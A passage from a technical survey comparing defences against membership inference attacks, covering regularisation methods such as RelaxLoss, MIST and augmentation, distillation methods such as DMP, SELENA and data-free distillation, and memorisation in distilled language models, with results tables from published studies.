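Here $R$ is a reference set of records that the classifier doesn't train on. $G$ is high when the attacker gives members a high probability and reference records a low one. Training alternates between a step that improves the attacker and a step that updates the classifier to lower its own loss and the attacker's gain together. A larger $\beta$ increases privacy but reduces accuracy. The classifier is trained against this particular attacker, so the method protects against other attacks only to the extent that they rely on the same evidence.

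*RelaxLoss* (2022) sets a floor under the training loss. For each batch of records, the algorithm compares the average loss $L_{\text{batch}}$ with a chosen threshold $\kappa$:

- If $L_{\text{batch}} > \kappa$, it takes an ordinary gradient descent step, which lowers the loss.
- If $L_{\text{batch}} \le \kappa$, it takes a modified gradient ascent step, which raises the loss back towards the threshold.

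The training loss therefore hovers around $\kappa$ and never approaches zero, which narrows the gap between the loss distributions of members and non-members.

*MIST* (2023) proposes membership-invariant subspace training, which tries to make the model's prediction on each record the same as if that record had not been in the training set. The algorithm divides the training set into $C$ subsets and trains a separate copy of the model on each. A second phase uses a "cross-difference" loss to bring each copy's predictions on its own records closer to those of copies trained on other subsets. The algorithm then merges the copies and starts the next round. Holding $C$ copies takes $C$ times the memory. Of the methods here, MIST comes closest to targeting the difference that LiRA measures. In its original evaluation, it protected better than the baselines against black-box attacks, most clearly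 on the most vulnerable records.

### Eight mechanisms against two attacks

Kaya, Hong and Dumitraş (2020) ran the widest side-by-side test of ordinary regularisers in *On the Effectiveness of Regularization Against Membership Inference Attacks*. They trained small convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, varied the strength of eight mechanisms one at a time, and used two attacks. The loss attack classifies a record as a member if its loss is below the average training loss. The output attack, which Salem and colleagues designed, trains a classifier on the model's full list of probabilities for some records whose membership the attacker already knows.

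Without regularisation, the loss attack had an advantage of 9.6 points on Fashion-MNIST, 35.8 on CIFAR-10 and 68.9 on CIFAR-100. When Kaya and colleagues set each mechanism to give the best accuracy, as a developer normally would, the attack's advantage fell by an average of 40%, 22% and 14% respectively. Allowing a relative accuracy loss of up to 5% raised these reductions to 82%, 44% and 35%. Regularisation therefore reduced the advantage by a smaller proportion on harder tasks, and settings chosen for accuracy alone gave little protection.

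The table shows seven of the mechanisms on CIFAR-100 within the 5% limit. All figures are changes from the unregularised model, on which the output attack had an advantage of 49.9 points.

| Mechanism | Loss attack's advantage | Output attack's advantage | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | −79.8% | −87.6% | −4.4% |
| Distillation | −68.6% | −99.4% | −4.2% |
| Spatial dropout | −52.9% | −53.1% | −2.0% |
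| Label smoothing | −36.4% | +23.4% | +5.6% |
| Weight decay | −18.9% | +26.6% | −2.4% |
| Dropout | −7.8% | −9.4% | −1.4% |
| Early stopping | −7.7% | −1.4% | −1.1% |

The eighth mechanism, adding random noise to the training images, lowered the loss attack's advantage by only 2.9%. Distillation counts as a regulariser here because Kaya and colleagues used it to soften the training labels.

Label smoothing made the model more accurate but also more vulnerable to the output attack. At the setting with the highest CIFAR-100 accuracy, 5.9% above the unregularised model, the loss attack's advantage fell by about a third, but the output attack's rose by 58.7%, from about 50 points to 79. Kaya and colleagues suggest that the network overfits to the smoothed labels, so its outputs are smoother on training records than on new ones. The loss attack does not detect this because it uses only the probability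 of the correct class, while the output attack uses all 100 probabilities. An evaluator who ran only the loss attack would have concluded that label smoothing improved both accuracy and privacy.

Both attacks predate LiRA, and the study measured their average success, so it provides little evidence about whether an attacker could confidently identify individual records. Its ranking of the mechanisms may also depend on the networks and training recipe.

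### Adversarial regularisation against early stopping

In its original evaluation, adversarial regularisation reduced the accuracy of a neural-network attack to 51.6% on Purchase-100 and 51.0% on Texas-100, a set of hospital records with 100 types of procedure. Both figures are close to guessing. Song and Mittal (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, used simpler attacks on classifiers trained in the same way. These attacks compare a single number, such as the confidence in the correct class, with a separate threshold for each class, which the attacker sets using shadow models trained with the defence.

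Song and Mittal also added a control that the original evaluation lacked. Because the defence lowers accuracy, they saved the undefended model after every pass over the data and picked the version whose test accuracy was closest to the defended model's. The last column of the table gives the best result among their attacks.

| Dataset and model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy |
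|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100, undefended | 99.8% | 80.9% | 67.1% |
| Purchase-100, adversarial regularisation | 92.7% | 76.6% | 59.5% |
| Purchase-100, early stopping | 92.9% | 76.4% | 59.2% |
| Texas-100, undefended | 81.0% | 52.3% | 67.8% |
| Texas-100, adversarial regularisation | 56.6% | 46.4% | 58.6% |
| Texas-100, early stopping | 59.3% | 47.9% | 59.5% |

Adversarial regularisation reduces leakage, but stopping ordinary training early reduces it by about as much at similar accuracy, without a second network or a reference set. On Texas-100, the early-stopped model is slightly more accurate and slightly easier to attack than the adversarially regularised one.

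The original figure of 51.6% should have raised suspicion, because the gap attack was right 58.1% of the time on the defended Purchase-100 model. An attack on the probabilities that does worse than the gap attack is a sign of confidence masking. The simple threshold attacks reached 59.5%, so most of what they detected on this model was the accuracy gap. These figures are also averages, so they don't show whether either method protects the most exposed records.

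### Combined regularisation against LiRA

Modern developers rarely use only one regulariser. Jebreel and colleagues tested combinations against online LiRA with 256 shadow models, a much harder test than the earlier ones. Their CIFAR-10 baseline followed Carlini and colleagues' recipe, with flips, crops, Cutout and mild weight decay. The regularised version replaced Cutout with CutMix, added rotations and colour changes, doubled the weight decay and introduced 10% dropout. The third version was a network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned for a few epochs with the same augmentations.

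| Dataset and training | Test accuracy | Loss ratio | Online LiRA, TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, baseline | 93.6% | 71.0 | 10.3% |
| CIFAR-10, regularised | 94.1% | 1.88 | 2.7% |
| CIFAR-10, regularised and pretrained | 97.0% | 1.36 | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-100, baseline | 69.3% | 10.16 | 15.8% |
| CIFAR-100, regularised | 68.2% | 1.50 | 3.1% |
| CIFAR-100, regularised and pretrained | 83.6% | 1.84 | 2.4% |
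| Purchase-100, baseline | 94.9% | 1.70 | 4.5% |
| Purchase-100, regularised | 93.2% | 1.22 | 0.8% |

On CIFAR-10, leakage fell by a factor of nearly four while accuracy rose slightly. With the shared-variance version of LiRA, which is stronger on these models, the last two CIFAR-10 figures become 3.5% and 0.8%, but the reductions remain large.

Augmentation accounted for much of the improvement. Jebreel and colleagues tried 22 settings on a second CIFAR-10 network and attacked each with the shared-variance version of LiRA:

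| Training | Test accuracy | Loss ratio | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips | 93.0% | 714 | 8.5% |
| Crops, flips and Cutout | 93.8% | 26 | 5.9% |
| Crops, flips, rotation, colour changes and CutMix | 93.7% | 1.59 | 1.9% |
| The same, with 10% dropout and doubled weight decay | 93.2% | 1.42 | 1.2% |

Part of this drop may be due to how the attack was run. For every image model, the attacker queried the same 18 shifted and mirrored copies, although the stronger training recipes also used rotated, recoloured and mixed images. LiRA works less well when the attacker guesses the augmentation wrongly, so querying copies like those used in training might recover some of the signal.

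Pretraining helps because the network starts with general visual features and needs fewer passes over the private data. Pretraining the original type of network also cut LiRA's TPR by more than a factor of ten, so the change of architecture doesn't explain the gain. The result covers only the records used in fine-tuning. Records in the pretraining set are also exposed to membership inference, which doesn't matter for a public collection such as ImageNet but would for private data.

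These figures all cover the whole population, so even with 0.5% for the pretrained network, an attacker might still be able to identify a small group of records almost every time.

### How well generalisation predicts leakage

Rahmani, Jafari Siavoshani and Rohban (2026), in *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective*, also used LiRA to study augmentation. They trained one network architecture on a fixed set of 30,000 CIFAR images. Without augmentation, the network reached 76.6% test accuracy and LiRA had a TPR of 19.6% at an FPR of 0.1%. Random cropping alone raised accuracy to 84.3% and cut the TPR to 0.73%. Combining cropping, mirroring, Cutout and an automatically designed set of image changes gave 89.2% accuracy and a TPR of 0.18%, close to the 0.1% that guessing would achieve.

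They then attacked more than 1,000 such models. The TPR rose steadily with the gap between training and test accuracy, and the gap predicted it much better than test accuracy did. But leakage varied by up to a factor of ten among models with the same gap, and by up to a factor of 100 among models with the same test accuracy. So a comparison of defences can't use the gap in place of an attack.

Rahmani and colleagues also conclude that heavy augmentation protects a model even from an attacker who knows the training recipe. When the target used only the automatically designed changes, shadow models trained in the same way made the attack up to five times as successful. When the target used every technique, matching shadow models made the attack less successful than conventionally trained ones did. This is odd, because an attacker who knows the recipe is free to ignore it. It suggests that the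 attack was poorly suited to heavily augmented models, perhaps because each shadow model saw different random copies, and that a better attack might find more leakage.

### Outliers and mislabelled records

RelaxLoss shows that attack results pooled over a population can greatly understate the leakage from some records. Aerni and colleagues raised its loss threshold as far as they could while keeping CIFAR-10 accuracy above 88%. The resulting threshold of 0.59 corresponds to a confidence of about 55% in the correct class. At an FPR of 0.1%, LiRA's TPR was 2.2% when pooled over ordinary records but 74.1% on 500 mislabelled canaries.

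In the same set-up, a baseline network without a dedicated defence had a TPR of 13.4% on ordinary records and 100% on its canaries. RelaxLoss therefore cut average leakage by a factor of six but protected only about a quarter of the canaries. It was also less accurate than the baseline, at 88.6% against 94.1%, partly because its published recipe leaves out augmentation. The baseline already used weight decay, flips and shifts, so the usual mild regularisation did not protect the canaries.

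The likely reason is that RelaxLoss controls the average loss of a batch, not the loss on each record. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a mislabelled image has a loss of 5 on a model that never trained on it and 1 on a model that did. A loss of 1 is well above the threshold, and the batch can still average about 0.59, but LiRA can easily detect the difference between 5 and 1. Any method that limits average overfitting has the same weakness, though a strong enough version may stop the network from fitting the wrong label at all.

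Jebreel and colleagues report no canary figures, so their results do not show whether combined regularisation protects mislabelled records. MIST's stated aim is to protect the most vulnerable records, but Aerni and colleagues did not test it, so the claim that it does so rests on its original evaluation.

Regularisation can also leave whole groups exposed. Jebreel and colleagues warn that scarce data or unbalanced classes can bring back the loss gaps that regularisation normally closes. A hospital model may generalise well overall and still memorise the records of the few patients with a rare diagnosis.

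### Signals that regularisation hides

A regulariser can also defeat the usual attacks while members and non-members remain different in some other respect. Kaya and colleagues looked for such differences with a white-box measure that they call distance-to-confident. It works as follows:

1. Find the model's median loss on its training set. A record with a lower loss lies in a "confident region".
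2. For a record outside that region, use the model's gradients to change the image slightly in the direction that lowers its loss.
3. Repeat, for up to 100 tiny steps, until the loss drops below the median.
4. Record the largest change to any pixel. This is the record's distance.

If training has left no trace, members and non-members should have the same average distance. Kaya and colleagues report the difference as a percentage of the non-members' distance. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for models with a relative accuracy loss of at most 15%.

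| Mechanism | Loss attack's advantage | Distance gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8 points | 54.5% |
| Noise on the images | 19.7 points | 55.6% |
| Label smoothing | 19.3 points | 37.2% |
| Weight decay | 6.7 points | 20.0% |
| Distillation | 5.4 points | 22.2% |
| Spatial dropout | 2.8 points | 10.8% |
| Random cropping | 2.2 points | 3.9% |

Noise nearly halved the loss attack's advantage but left the distance gap as wide as before. Kaya and colleagues suspect that the noise only obscures where the confident regions are, without preventing overfitting. Distillation looked better than weight decay against the loss attack and slightly worse on distance. Cropping did well on both measures, which is better evidence that it removes the signal.

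The distance gap is a difference between two averages, so it doesn't show how many records someone could identify, and Kaya and colleagues left turning it into an attack for later work. But the boundary attack of Choquette-Choo and colleagues uses a similar distance and needs only labels, so an outsider could plausibly exploit such a difference. On Fashion-MNIST, the gap also persisted in models trained with weak differential privacy, even though the loss attack was already close to guessing on them. It shrank only when ε fell below about 2.

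### Attackers with other access

Most of these results assume that the attacker sees the final model's probabilities. Also giving the attacker the weights may not help much against undefended supervised models. On a CIFAR-100 network, Song and Mittal found that the white-box attack of Nasr and colleagues was right 74.3% of the time, compared with 73.7% for a simple threshold on the confidence. The difference was larger on Purchase-100, at 73.4% against 67.1%.

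Regularised models need a separate white-box test, because a method that flattens the outputs may still leave evidence of membership in the weights. Leino and Fredrikson found that dropout hardly weakened their white-box attack, and the distance-to-confident results suggest a similar problem with noise. MIST's design and evaluation concern black-box attacks, so they don't show that it protects a model that people can download.

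Regularisation also gives little protection against membership inference by the server in federated learning. Early stopping reduces how many updates the server sees, but each update is still computed directly from a party's records.

### Regularisation that costs accuracy

Any regulariser will stop membership inference if it is strong enough, because a model that has learned nothing has nothing to leak. Jebreel and colleagues varied dropout and weight decay separately on their second CIFAR-10 network, keeping crops, flips and Cutout throughout:

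| Setting | Test accuracy | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| No dropout, weight decay 0.0005 | 93.8% | 5.9% |
| 10% dropout | 92.8% | 3.2% |
| 25% dropout | 92.2% | 2.2% |
| 50% dropout | 90.0% | 1.0% |
| Weight decay 0.005 | 92.2% | 1.4% |
| Weight decay 0.01 | 89.3% | 0.5% |
| Weight decay 0.05 | 18.9% | 0.1% |

Attacks on the last model do no better than guessing, and its loss ratio is a perfect 1.00, but it classifies fewer than one image in five correctly. A low loss ratio is therefore meaningful only when read alongside accuracy.

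Early stopping involves a similar trade-off between privacy and accuracy. In Rahmani and colleagues' experiments without augmentation, LiRA's TPR was 18.3% at the end of training and 4.6% at an earlier checkpoint, where test accuracy was 4.5 points lower. Reducing the TPR to 0.16% required stopping at 68.3% accuracy instead of 76.8%.

Combining methods can make the loss of accuracy much worse. On CIFAR-100, Kaya and colleagues found that cropping with spatial dropout cut the loss attack's advantage by 96% but reduced the model's accuracy by 31% in relative terms. Cropping with very early stopping almost closed the distance gap but reduced accuracy by 46%, because heavy cropping slows learning, so the network needs more passes over the data. Distillation speeds up learning, so stopping it equally early reduced accuracy by only 8%. Developers therefore have to tune a combination as a whole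 and compare it with an undefended model stopped at the same accuracy.

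## Knowledge distillation: what the student inherits from its teacher

Regularisation still trains the released model directly on the private records. Distillation can avoid this by releasing a student that has learned only from a teacher's predictions on other inputs. These predictions are usually *soft* labels, which give the teacher's probability for every class. If the teacher gives a picture 70% for cat and 25% for dog, the student also learns that the two classes look alike. Many researchers have expected this indirect training to protect the private records.

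### The data-processing inequality

Information theory supports part of this argument. Let $m$ be 1 if the target record was in the private set and 0 if it wasn't, let $f_T$ be the teacher and $f_S$ the student. If the private records affect the student only through the teacher, the data-processing inequality gives

$$I(m; f_S) \le I(m; f_T)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing the model reduces uncertainty about $m$. In terms of attacks, anyone who holds the teacher could run the distillation, obtain a student and attack that. Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, conclude that attacks on the student can be no more powerful than attacks on the teacher.

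The inequality sets an upper limit, which can be very high. In an undefended model, LiRA identifies the most exposed CIFAR-10 image almost every time, and a student that revealed this image almost as reliably would still satisfy the inequality.

The inequality also compares the best possible attacks, by someone who has the teacher's weights. Known attacks needn't follow the same order. The inequality fails if private information reaches the student by a second route, for example if the student trains on the private records themselves or on images from a generator trained on them.

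### DMP and the choice of reference data

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Membership Privacy for Machine Learning Models Through Knowledge Transfer*, proposed distillation for membership privacy (DMP). It assumes that the developer has a pool of unlabelled records from the same population as the private ones, as a bank or hospital often does. It has three phases:

1. Train an unprotected teacher on the private records in the ordinary way.
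2. From the pool, choose reference records on which the teacher's predictions have low entropy, and store those predictions.
3. Train a student with the same architecture to reproduce the stored predictions, by minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

Entropy measures how spread out a prediction is. For probabilities $p_i$, it equals $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$. A prediction of 99% for one class and 1% for another has an entropy of 0.06, and an even split between two classes has an entropy of 0.69.

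The reason for preferring low entropy comes from the Boltzmann assumption of Sablayrolles and colleagues. Let $f_T'$ be the teacher that the developer would have trained without the private record $z$. Under that assumption, the presence of $z$ changes the log-probability of obtaining a particular student by at most

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{x}\Big|\,\text{KL}\big(f_T(x)\,\|\,f_S(x)\big)-\text{KL}\big(f_T'(x)\,\|\,f_S(x)\big)\Big|$$

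where the sum runs over the reference records. The best reference records are therefore those whose predictions would hardly change if $z$ disappeared from the private set. Retraining the teacher without each private record in turn would take far too long, so Shejwalkar and Houmansadr use an approximation. The effect of $z$ on the loss at $x$ is roughly $|\nabla\ell(x)^\top H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z)|$, with $H$ the Hessian of the training loss, and this is small when the gradient at $x$ is small. A low loss usually goes with a small gradient. But the reference records have no labels, so nobody can compute their loss, and entropy takes its place.

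That last substitution is the weak step because it treats a confident prediction as a correct one. Suppose the private set contains a cat labelled "truck" and the teacher has memorised it. The teacher may then also confidently label a very similar cat in the reference pool a truck. DMP would keep this prediction because its entropy is low, even though it depends almost entirely on one private record. The derivation also relies on the Boltzmann assumption, which ordinary SGD doesn't satisfy.

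On average, the entropy criterion works as intended. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr trained a teacher on 10,000 Purchase-100 records, ranked the remaining records by entropy and trained a separate student on each successive group of 10,000. As the entropy of the group rose, the student became more accurate but also easier to attack. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they had too few images to select among, so they used all 25,000 that the teacher hadn't trained on. The image results therefore don't test the criterion.

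The table compares DMP with an undefended model and with adversarial regularisation. The attacker uses the white-box attack of Nasr and colleagues and already knows half of the private records.

| Dataset | Undefended: test accuracy | Attack accuracy | Adversarial regularisation: test accuracy | Attack accuracy | DMP: test accuracy | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100 | 76.0% | 77.1% | 56.5% | 55.8% | 74.1% | 55.3% |
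| Texas-100 | 48.7% | 84.0% | 33.5% | 58.2% | 48.6% | 55.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (large network) | 65.5% | 82.3% | 33.9% | 54.2% | 65.3% | 54.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 67.5% | 77.9% | 53.4% | 51.9% | 65.0% | 51.3% |

Across all six combinations of dataset and network tested, DMP reduced accuracy by at most 2.5 points and kept the white-box attack's success rate below 56%. Black-box attacks did about as well or slightly worse. These results are strong, but they show average success, and the white-box attack, from Nasr and colleagues, is weaker than LiRA.

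In the same experiments, the student still inherited something from its teacher. On Purchase-100, it classified the private records 10.1 percentage points more accurately than new ones, although it had trained on none of them. The gap attack would therefore be right about 55% of the time, which accounts for nearly all of the white-box attack's success.

DMP has two further settings, the *softmax temperature* and the number of reference records. Dividing the teacher's raw scores by a temperature above 1 before converting them to probabilities flattens the predictions. On CIFAR-100 with a small older network, raising the temperature from 2 to 6 lowered the attack's accuracy from 57.4% to 52.5%, but test accuracy also fell, from 37.3% to 32.8%. Using fewer reference records also lowers both.

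If no reference pool exists, the developer can train an image generator on the private records and use its output instead. The CIFAR-10 student trained on 25,000 generated images reached 56.8% test accuracy, compared with 65.0% for real images. Attack accuracy was 51.3% in both cases. This version loses the protection of the data-processing inequality, because information about the private images can reach the student through the generator without passing through the teacher.

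Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tried one adaptive attack, which flags a record as a member if it lies close to a reference record. The attack did little better than guessing, and they left stronger adaptive attacks to later work.

### SELENA's ensemble

Tang, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Membership Inference Attacks by Self-Distillation Through a Novel Ensemble Architecture*, designed SELENA for developers who have no reference pool. The student trains on the private records, but the label for each one comes only from models that did not train on it. An ensemble called Split-AI produces these labels:

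1. For each private record, pick 10 of 25 teacher models at random and exclude the record from their training.
2. Train the 25 teachers. Each one uses about 60% of the private records.
3. To predict on a private record, average the 10 teachers that didn't train on it.
4. To predict on any other input, pick a private record at random and average the 10 teachers that exclude that record.

Whether or not a photograph of a cat is in the private set, its prediction comes from 10 teachers that have never trained on it, so they treat it like any new photograph. Tang and colleagues proved that the output on a record has the same distribution in both cases, so an attacker who makes a single query with that exact record can only guess whether it was in the private set.

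Split-AI would be unsafe to release. An attacker can add a little noise to a photograph so that it no longer exactly matches any private record, and Split-AI may then use teachers trained on the original. Or the attacker can send the same photograph repeatedly and see whether the prediction changes. A member always gets the same prediction, whereas a non-member can get any of up to three million, depending on which 10 teachers Split-AI picks. Each query also requires running 10 models and searching the training set.

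SELENA therefore adds a second stage, in which the developer queries Split-AI once for every private record and trains a single student on the resulting soft labels. The developer can then delete the teachers and the labels. Tang and colleagues proved that the student keeps most of the protection against single direct queries if training is stable enough. They state that the proof doesn't extend to multiple queries, and that it can fail when similar records have different labels.

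SELENA's student was tested on Purchase-100, Texas-100 and CIFAR-100 with attacks on its probabilities, label-only attacks and attacks designed for SELENA. In the attacks designed for SELENA, an attacker who knew half of the private set trained a copy of Split-AI on it, estimated the soft label of each target record and compared it with the student's prediction. The best attack was right 54.3% of the time on Purchase-100, 55.1% on Texas-100 and 58.3% on CIFAR-100, and its advantage over random guessing was three to four times smaller than on undefended models. The student's test accuracy fell most on Purchase-100, by 3.9 points, and did not fall on Texas-100. All the attacks were black-box, so these results don't cover a student whose weights an attacker can download.

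### Data-free distillation

Data-free distillation needs neither a reference pool nor the private records once the teacher exists. Its usual purpose is to compress a model whose training data is no longer available, but privacy is another common motive. Aerni and colleagues tested one recent version, which works in rounds:

1. Train a teacher on the private images.
2. Train a generator to produce images that resemble the private ones statistically. Many networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which store the average and spread of their inputs during training. The generator learns to make images that reproduce these stored values in the teacher.
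3. Label the synthetic images with the teacher's predictions and train the student on them.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the student stops improving.

The student trained on about 61,000 images, added over 240 rounds of 256 each. In the experiments with canaries, it reached 91.8% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.1% for an undefended model.

The teacher's labels for the synthetic images depend on its weights, and therefore on whatever it memorised, even when the images are meaningless. Supporters of the method have overlooked this in arguing that it is private because the images are noisy and look nothing like the originals. Aerni and colleagues knew of no earlier work that had tested the method with membership inference.

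### Running LiRA through the whole process

Jagielski and colleagues tested distillation on its own with two forms of LiRA. Transfer LiRA trains shadow teachers, fits the IN and OUT curves to their scores and applies these curves directly to the student. End-to-End LiRA also distils each shadow teacher, trained with or without the target record, into a shadow student, and fits the curves to the students' scores instead. This requires the attacker to know the student set, the inputs the developer used for distillation.

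The CIFAR-10 experiments used 30,000 images for the teacher and 14,725 for the student, after 5,275 duplicates were removed. Purchase-100, Texas-100 and a collection of Wikipedia text were split similarly. The experiments used more than 1,000 models to compare, for each record, how often LiRA was right when attacking the teacher and when attacking the student.

Distillation lowered the attack's average accuracy and its TPR at low FPR, but it gave many individual records almost no protection. For 5% of the records, the attack's accuracy fell by less than 8 percentage points on CIFAR-10, less than 5 on Purchase-100 and less than 4 on Texas-100. Some of these records may have been hard to identify in the first place and had little to gain. However, records that were easy to identify through the teacher also tended to be easy to identify through the student, and many of them were barely better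 protected. Other records with similar exposure became much harder to identify, and random error explains only part of the difference.

### Leakage through unrelated images

The student had never trained on these records, so the information had to be in the teacher's predictions on other inputs. To find it, Jagielski and colleagues built an attack that looks only at those predictions and never queries any model on the target record:

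1. Train 4,000 shadow teachers, with the target record in the training sets of some and missing from the others.
2. For each image in the student set, collect the shadow teachers' scores for the *target's* class, whatever the image shows.
3. Fit an IN and an OUT curve to these scores for each image, as in LiRA.
4. Keep the ten or so images whose two curves have the most widely separated means, and multiply their likelihood ratios.

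One target was a photograph of a red parrot. Using predictions on ten other images, the attack determined with 73% accuracy whether the parrot was in the teacher's training set. Only two of the ten showed birds. The others were mainly objects with similar red tones, which a teacher trained on the parrot scored as slightly more bird-like.

The attack needs both the choice of score and the selection of images. It reached a TPR of 0.1% at an FPR of 0.01% on CIFAR-10 with them, but did no better than chance without them. That TPR is ten times the rate for guessing but still low, so the attack reveals little about most records. It is useful because it shows that membership information reaches the student through the small probabilities that the teacher assigns to the wrong classes, and through only a few of the student's inputs.

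Attacks on the finished student worked better than this attack on the teacher's predictions. By the data-processing inequality, the student can't contain more information than the labels it trained on. Training on those labels evidently makes the information easier to extract, perhaps because the student interpolates between the inputs.

The result also matters for *model extraction*, in which someone queries a commercial model many times and trains a copy on its answers. The copy is a student, so whoever trained it can run membership attacks on it without sending the target record to the original service.

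In a further experiment, the attacker poisoned the teacher's training set with wrongly labelled records, which is known to make a target record easier to identify. The target became more exposed both in the teacher itself and in the teacher's predictions on the student set. The increase in those predictions was what one would expect for any record equally exposed in the teacher, so distillation neither blocked the effect of the poisoning nor made it worse.

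In the second experiment, lowering the softmax temperature from 4 to 0.1 reduced the TPR of End-to-End LiRA by a factor of about four at an FPR of 0.1%, with similar accuracy. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr had found the opposite. Jagielski and colleagues suspect that high temperatures helped DMP only because they made the student less accurate. DMP's own figures are consistent with this, since accuracy and leakage fell together. Jagielski and colleagues don't recommend relying on a low temperature either, because nobody has yet designed an attack that adapts to it.

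### What canaries reveal

Jagielski and colleagues left ensemble defences such as SELENA to later work. Aerni and colleagues tested SELENA and data-free distillation with canaries, using standard LiRA on the final student. All rates in the table are TPRs at an FPR of 0.1% on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | Ordinary records | Canaries | Type of canary |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4% | 100.0% | Mislabelled images |
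| Data-free distillation | 1.3% | 72.2% | Mislabelled images |
| SELENA | 6.8% | 13.8% | Mislabelled images |
| SELENA | 6.8% | 52.7% | Mislabelled images with a copy in the pool |

Of the five empirical defences in the study, data-free distillation leaked the least on ordinary records but the second most on canaries, after RelaxLoss. None of these mislabelled images reached the student, so the wrong labels must have passed through the teacher's predictions on synthetic images. Aerni and colleagues didn't trace the path, but it is plausibly the same as in the parrot example. A teacher that has memorised a cat as a truck would also rate some cat-like synthetic images as trucks.

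SELENA does much better on mislabelled images without copies. The teachers that label such an image haven't trained on it, so they mostly give it the correct class and the student usually doesn't learn the wrong one. Even so, the attack's TPR on these images was about twice that on ordinary images.

The reason is that Tang and colleagues' theorem covers what Split-AI reveals when an attacker queries it on one record, but the student learns from Split-AI's predictions on all the private records. Suppose that a picture of a cat mislabelled "truck" has a near-copy in the private set with the correct label. When Split-AI labels the near-copy, it excludes the teachers that trained on the near-copy but not those that trained on the original. Each of the 10 remaining teachers has a 60% chance of having trained on the original, so on average six of them have. These six push the near-copy's label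 towards "truck", and the student learns to call both pictures trucks. If the original was never in the private set, no teacher makes this mistake.

Aerni and colleagues tested this explanation by attacking Split-AI directly. The attack did no better than guessing when they queried the canaries, as the theorem requires. It was about as successful as the attack on the finished student when they instead queried each canary's nearest neighbour in the rest of CIFAR-10, which accounts for the leakage even without deliberate copies.

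For the last row of the table, 250 images were copied and one of each pair was given a wrong label. The attack can succeed only when the copy is in the model's training set, which was true for half of the models, so the TPR is close to 50%. In a harsher version, where the copies also had the wrong labels and every model trained on them, the TPR rose to 99.7%.

How realistic this is depends on the data. Tang and colleagues thought similar records with different labels were unlikely in practice. Aerni and colleagues found several in CIFAR-10, including a bird that closely resembles one labelled "airplane", and a hairless cat that resembles a small dog. They found no near-copies that were both mislabelled, so the 99.7% is closer to what an attacker could achieve by inserting records into the training set. In a hospital database, two almost identical entries for one patient, one with a coding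 error, would reproduce the milder case of similar records with different labels.

These studies tested both students only with black-box attacks, not with attacks on their weights. The weights could matter for SELENA, because its student trains on the private records themselves.

### Language models

Developers of large language models use distillation mainly to make smaller, cheaper models. Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*, compared six methods, which differ in the text the student trains on and in how they measure the distance between its predictions and the teacher's. They split 11,000 instruction-and-answer examples into two halves with no duplicates between them, fine-tuned each teacher on one half and distilled it on the other. The teachers had 1.5 billion to 7 billion parameters.

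The students were tested with seven membership attacks. In the main comparison, the AUC ranged from 0.64 for GKD to 0.83 for ImitKD, in which the student trains on text that it generates itself. The most successful attacks usually compared the student's loss on a text with another model's loss. No distillation method kept the AUC near 0.5 against every attack.

At low false positive rates, the leakage was much smaller. Averaged over attacks and methods, the TPR at an FPR of 1% was about 1.6% for GPT-2 students and 1.8% for OPT students. The best attack on the OPT teacher had a TPR of 69%. So on average distillation removed most of an attacker's ability to identify texts with confidence. But the study used no canaries and gave no per-record results, so a few texts could still be as exposed as before.

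Three choices affected the leakage:

- Students that trained on the teacher's own generated text (a method called SeqKD) were the most exposed at low FPR. On the OPT models, their TPR at an FPR of 1% was 67% higher than with the other methods. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a teacher sometimes reproduces private sentences, which then enter the student's training data.
- Replacing the usual KL divergence with its reverse, which penalises the student for giving weight to text that the teacher considers unlikely, lowered the AUC. Training on more student-generated text raised it, from 0.69 to 0.76 for one GPT-2 student.
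- Smaller students leaked less but were less useful. The smallest OPT student had an average AUC 11% below that of the largest, and kept 83% of the teacher's performance instead of 98%.

Only one of the attacks, MoPe, uses the weights. It perturbs them slightly and measures how much the loss on a text changes. It was weak even against the GPT-2 teacher, with an AUC of 0.61 compared with 0.97 for a simple loss attack, so it is a poor test of what an attacker could learn from a student's weights.

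Membership is different from *memorisation*, which in this literature means that a model can reproduce a training text word for word. For 11.35% of the texts, Zhang and colleagues' student models reproduced as many tokens (words or pieces of words) as the teacher did. Membership attacks worked worst on the kinds of text that the students memorised most, such as classification and questions about a given passage. The students memorised creative writing less, and attacks on it worked better.

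Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, asked whether distilling a small model is safer than fine-tuning it. They fine-tuned a teacher with 12 billion parameters on a million web texts. They trained two models with 1.4 billion parameters on the same texts, one by distillation and one by ordinary fine-tuning. A text counted as memorised if a model given its first 50 tokens produced the next 50 exactly. The teacher had memorised 0.33% of the texts, the fine-tuned model 0.17% and the student 0.07%. The student also predicted new text slightly better than the fine-tuned model. The ordering was the same in two other model families.

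They attribute this to the training loss. Ordinary training rewards a model for giving the actual next word as much probability as possible, even in a text that it is too small to model well, so it memorises the text. A student that can't match the teacher's confident prediction can make a more spread-out one instead. Of the 706 texts that the student memorised, the teacher and the fine-tuned model had both memorised 676, mostly repetitive text. The student memorised only 18 of the 1,955 texts that the teacher had memorised and the fine-tuned model hadn't. A student trained on the teacher's generated text memorised the same share overall but 50 of those harder texts. Borkar and colleagues note that, for machine translation, a 2025 study by Dankers and Raunak found that students trained on their teacher's generated text usually do inherit its memorisation.

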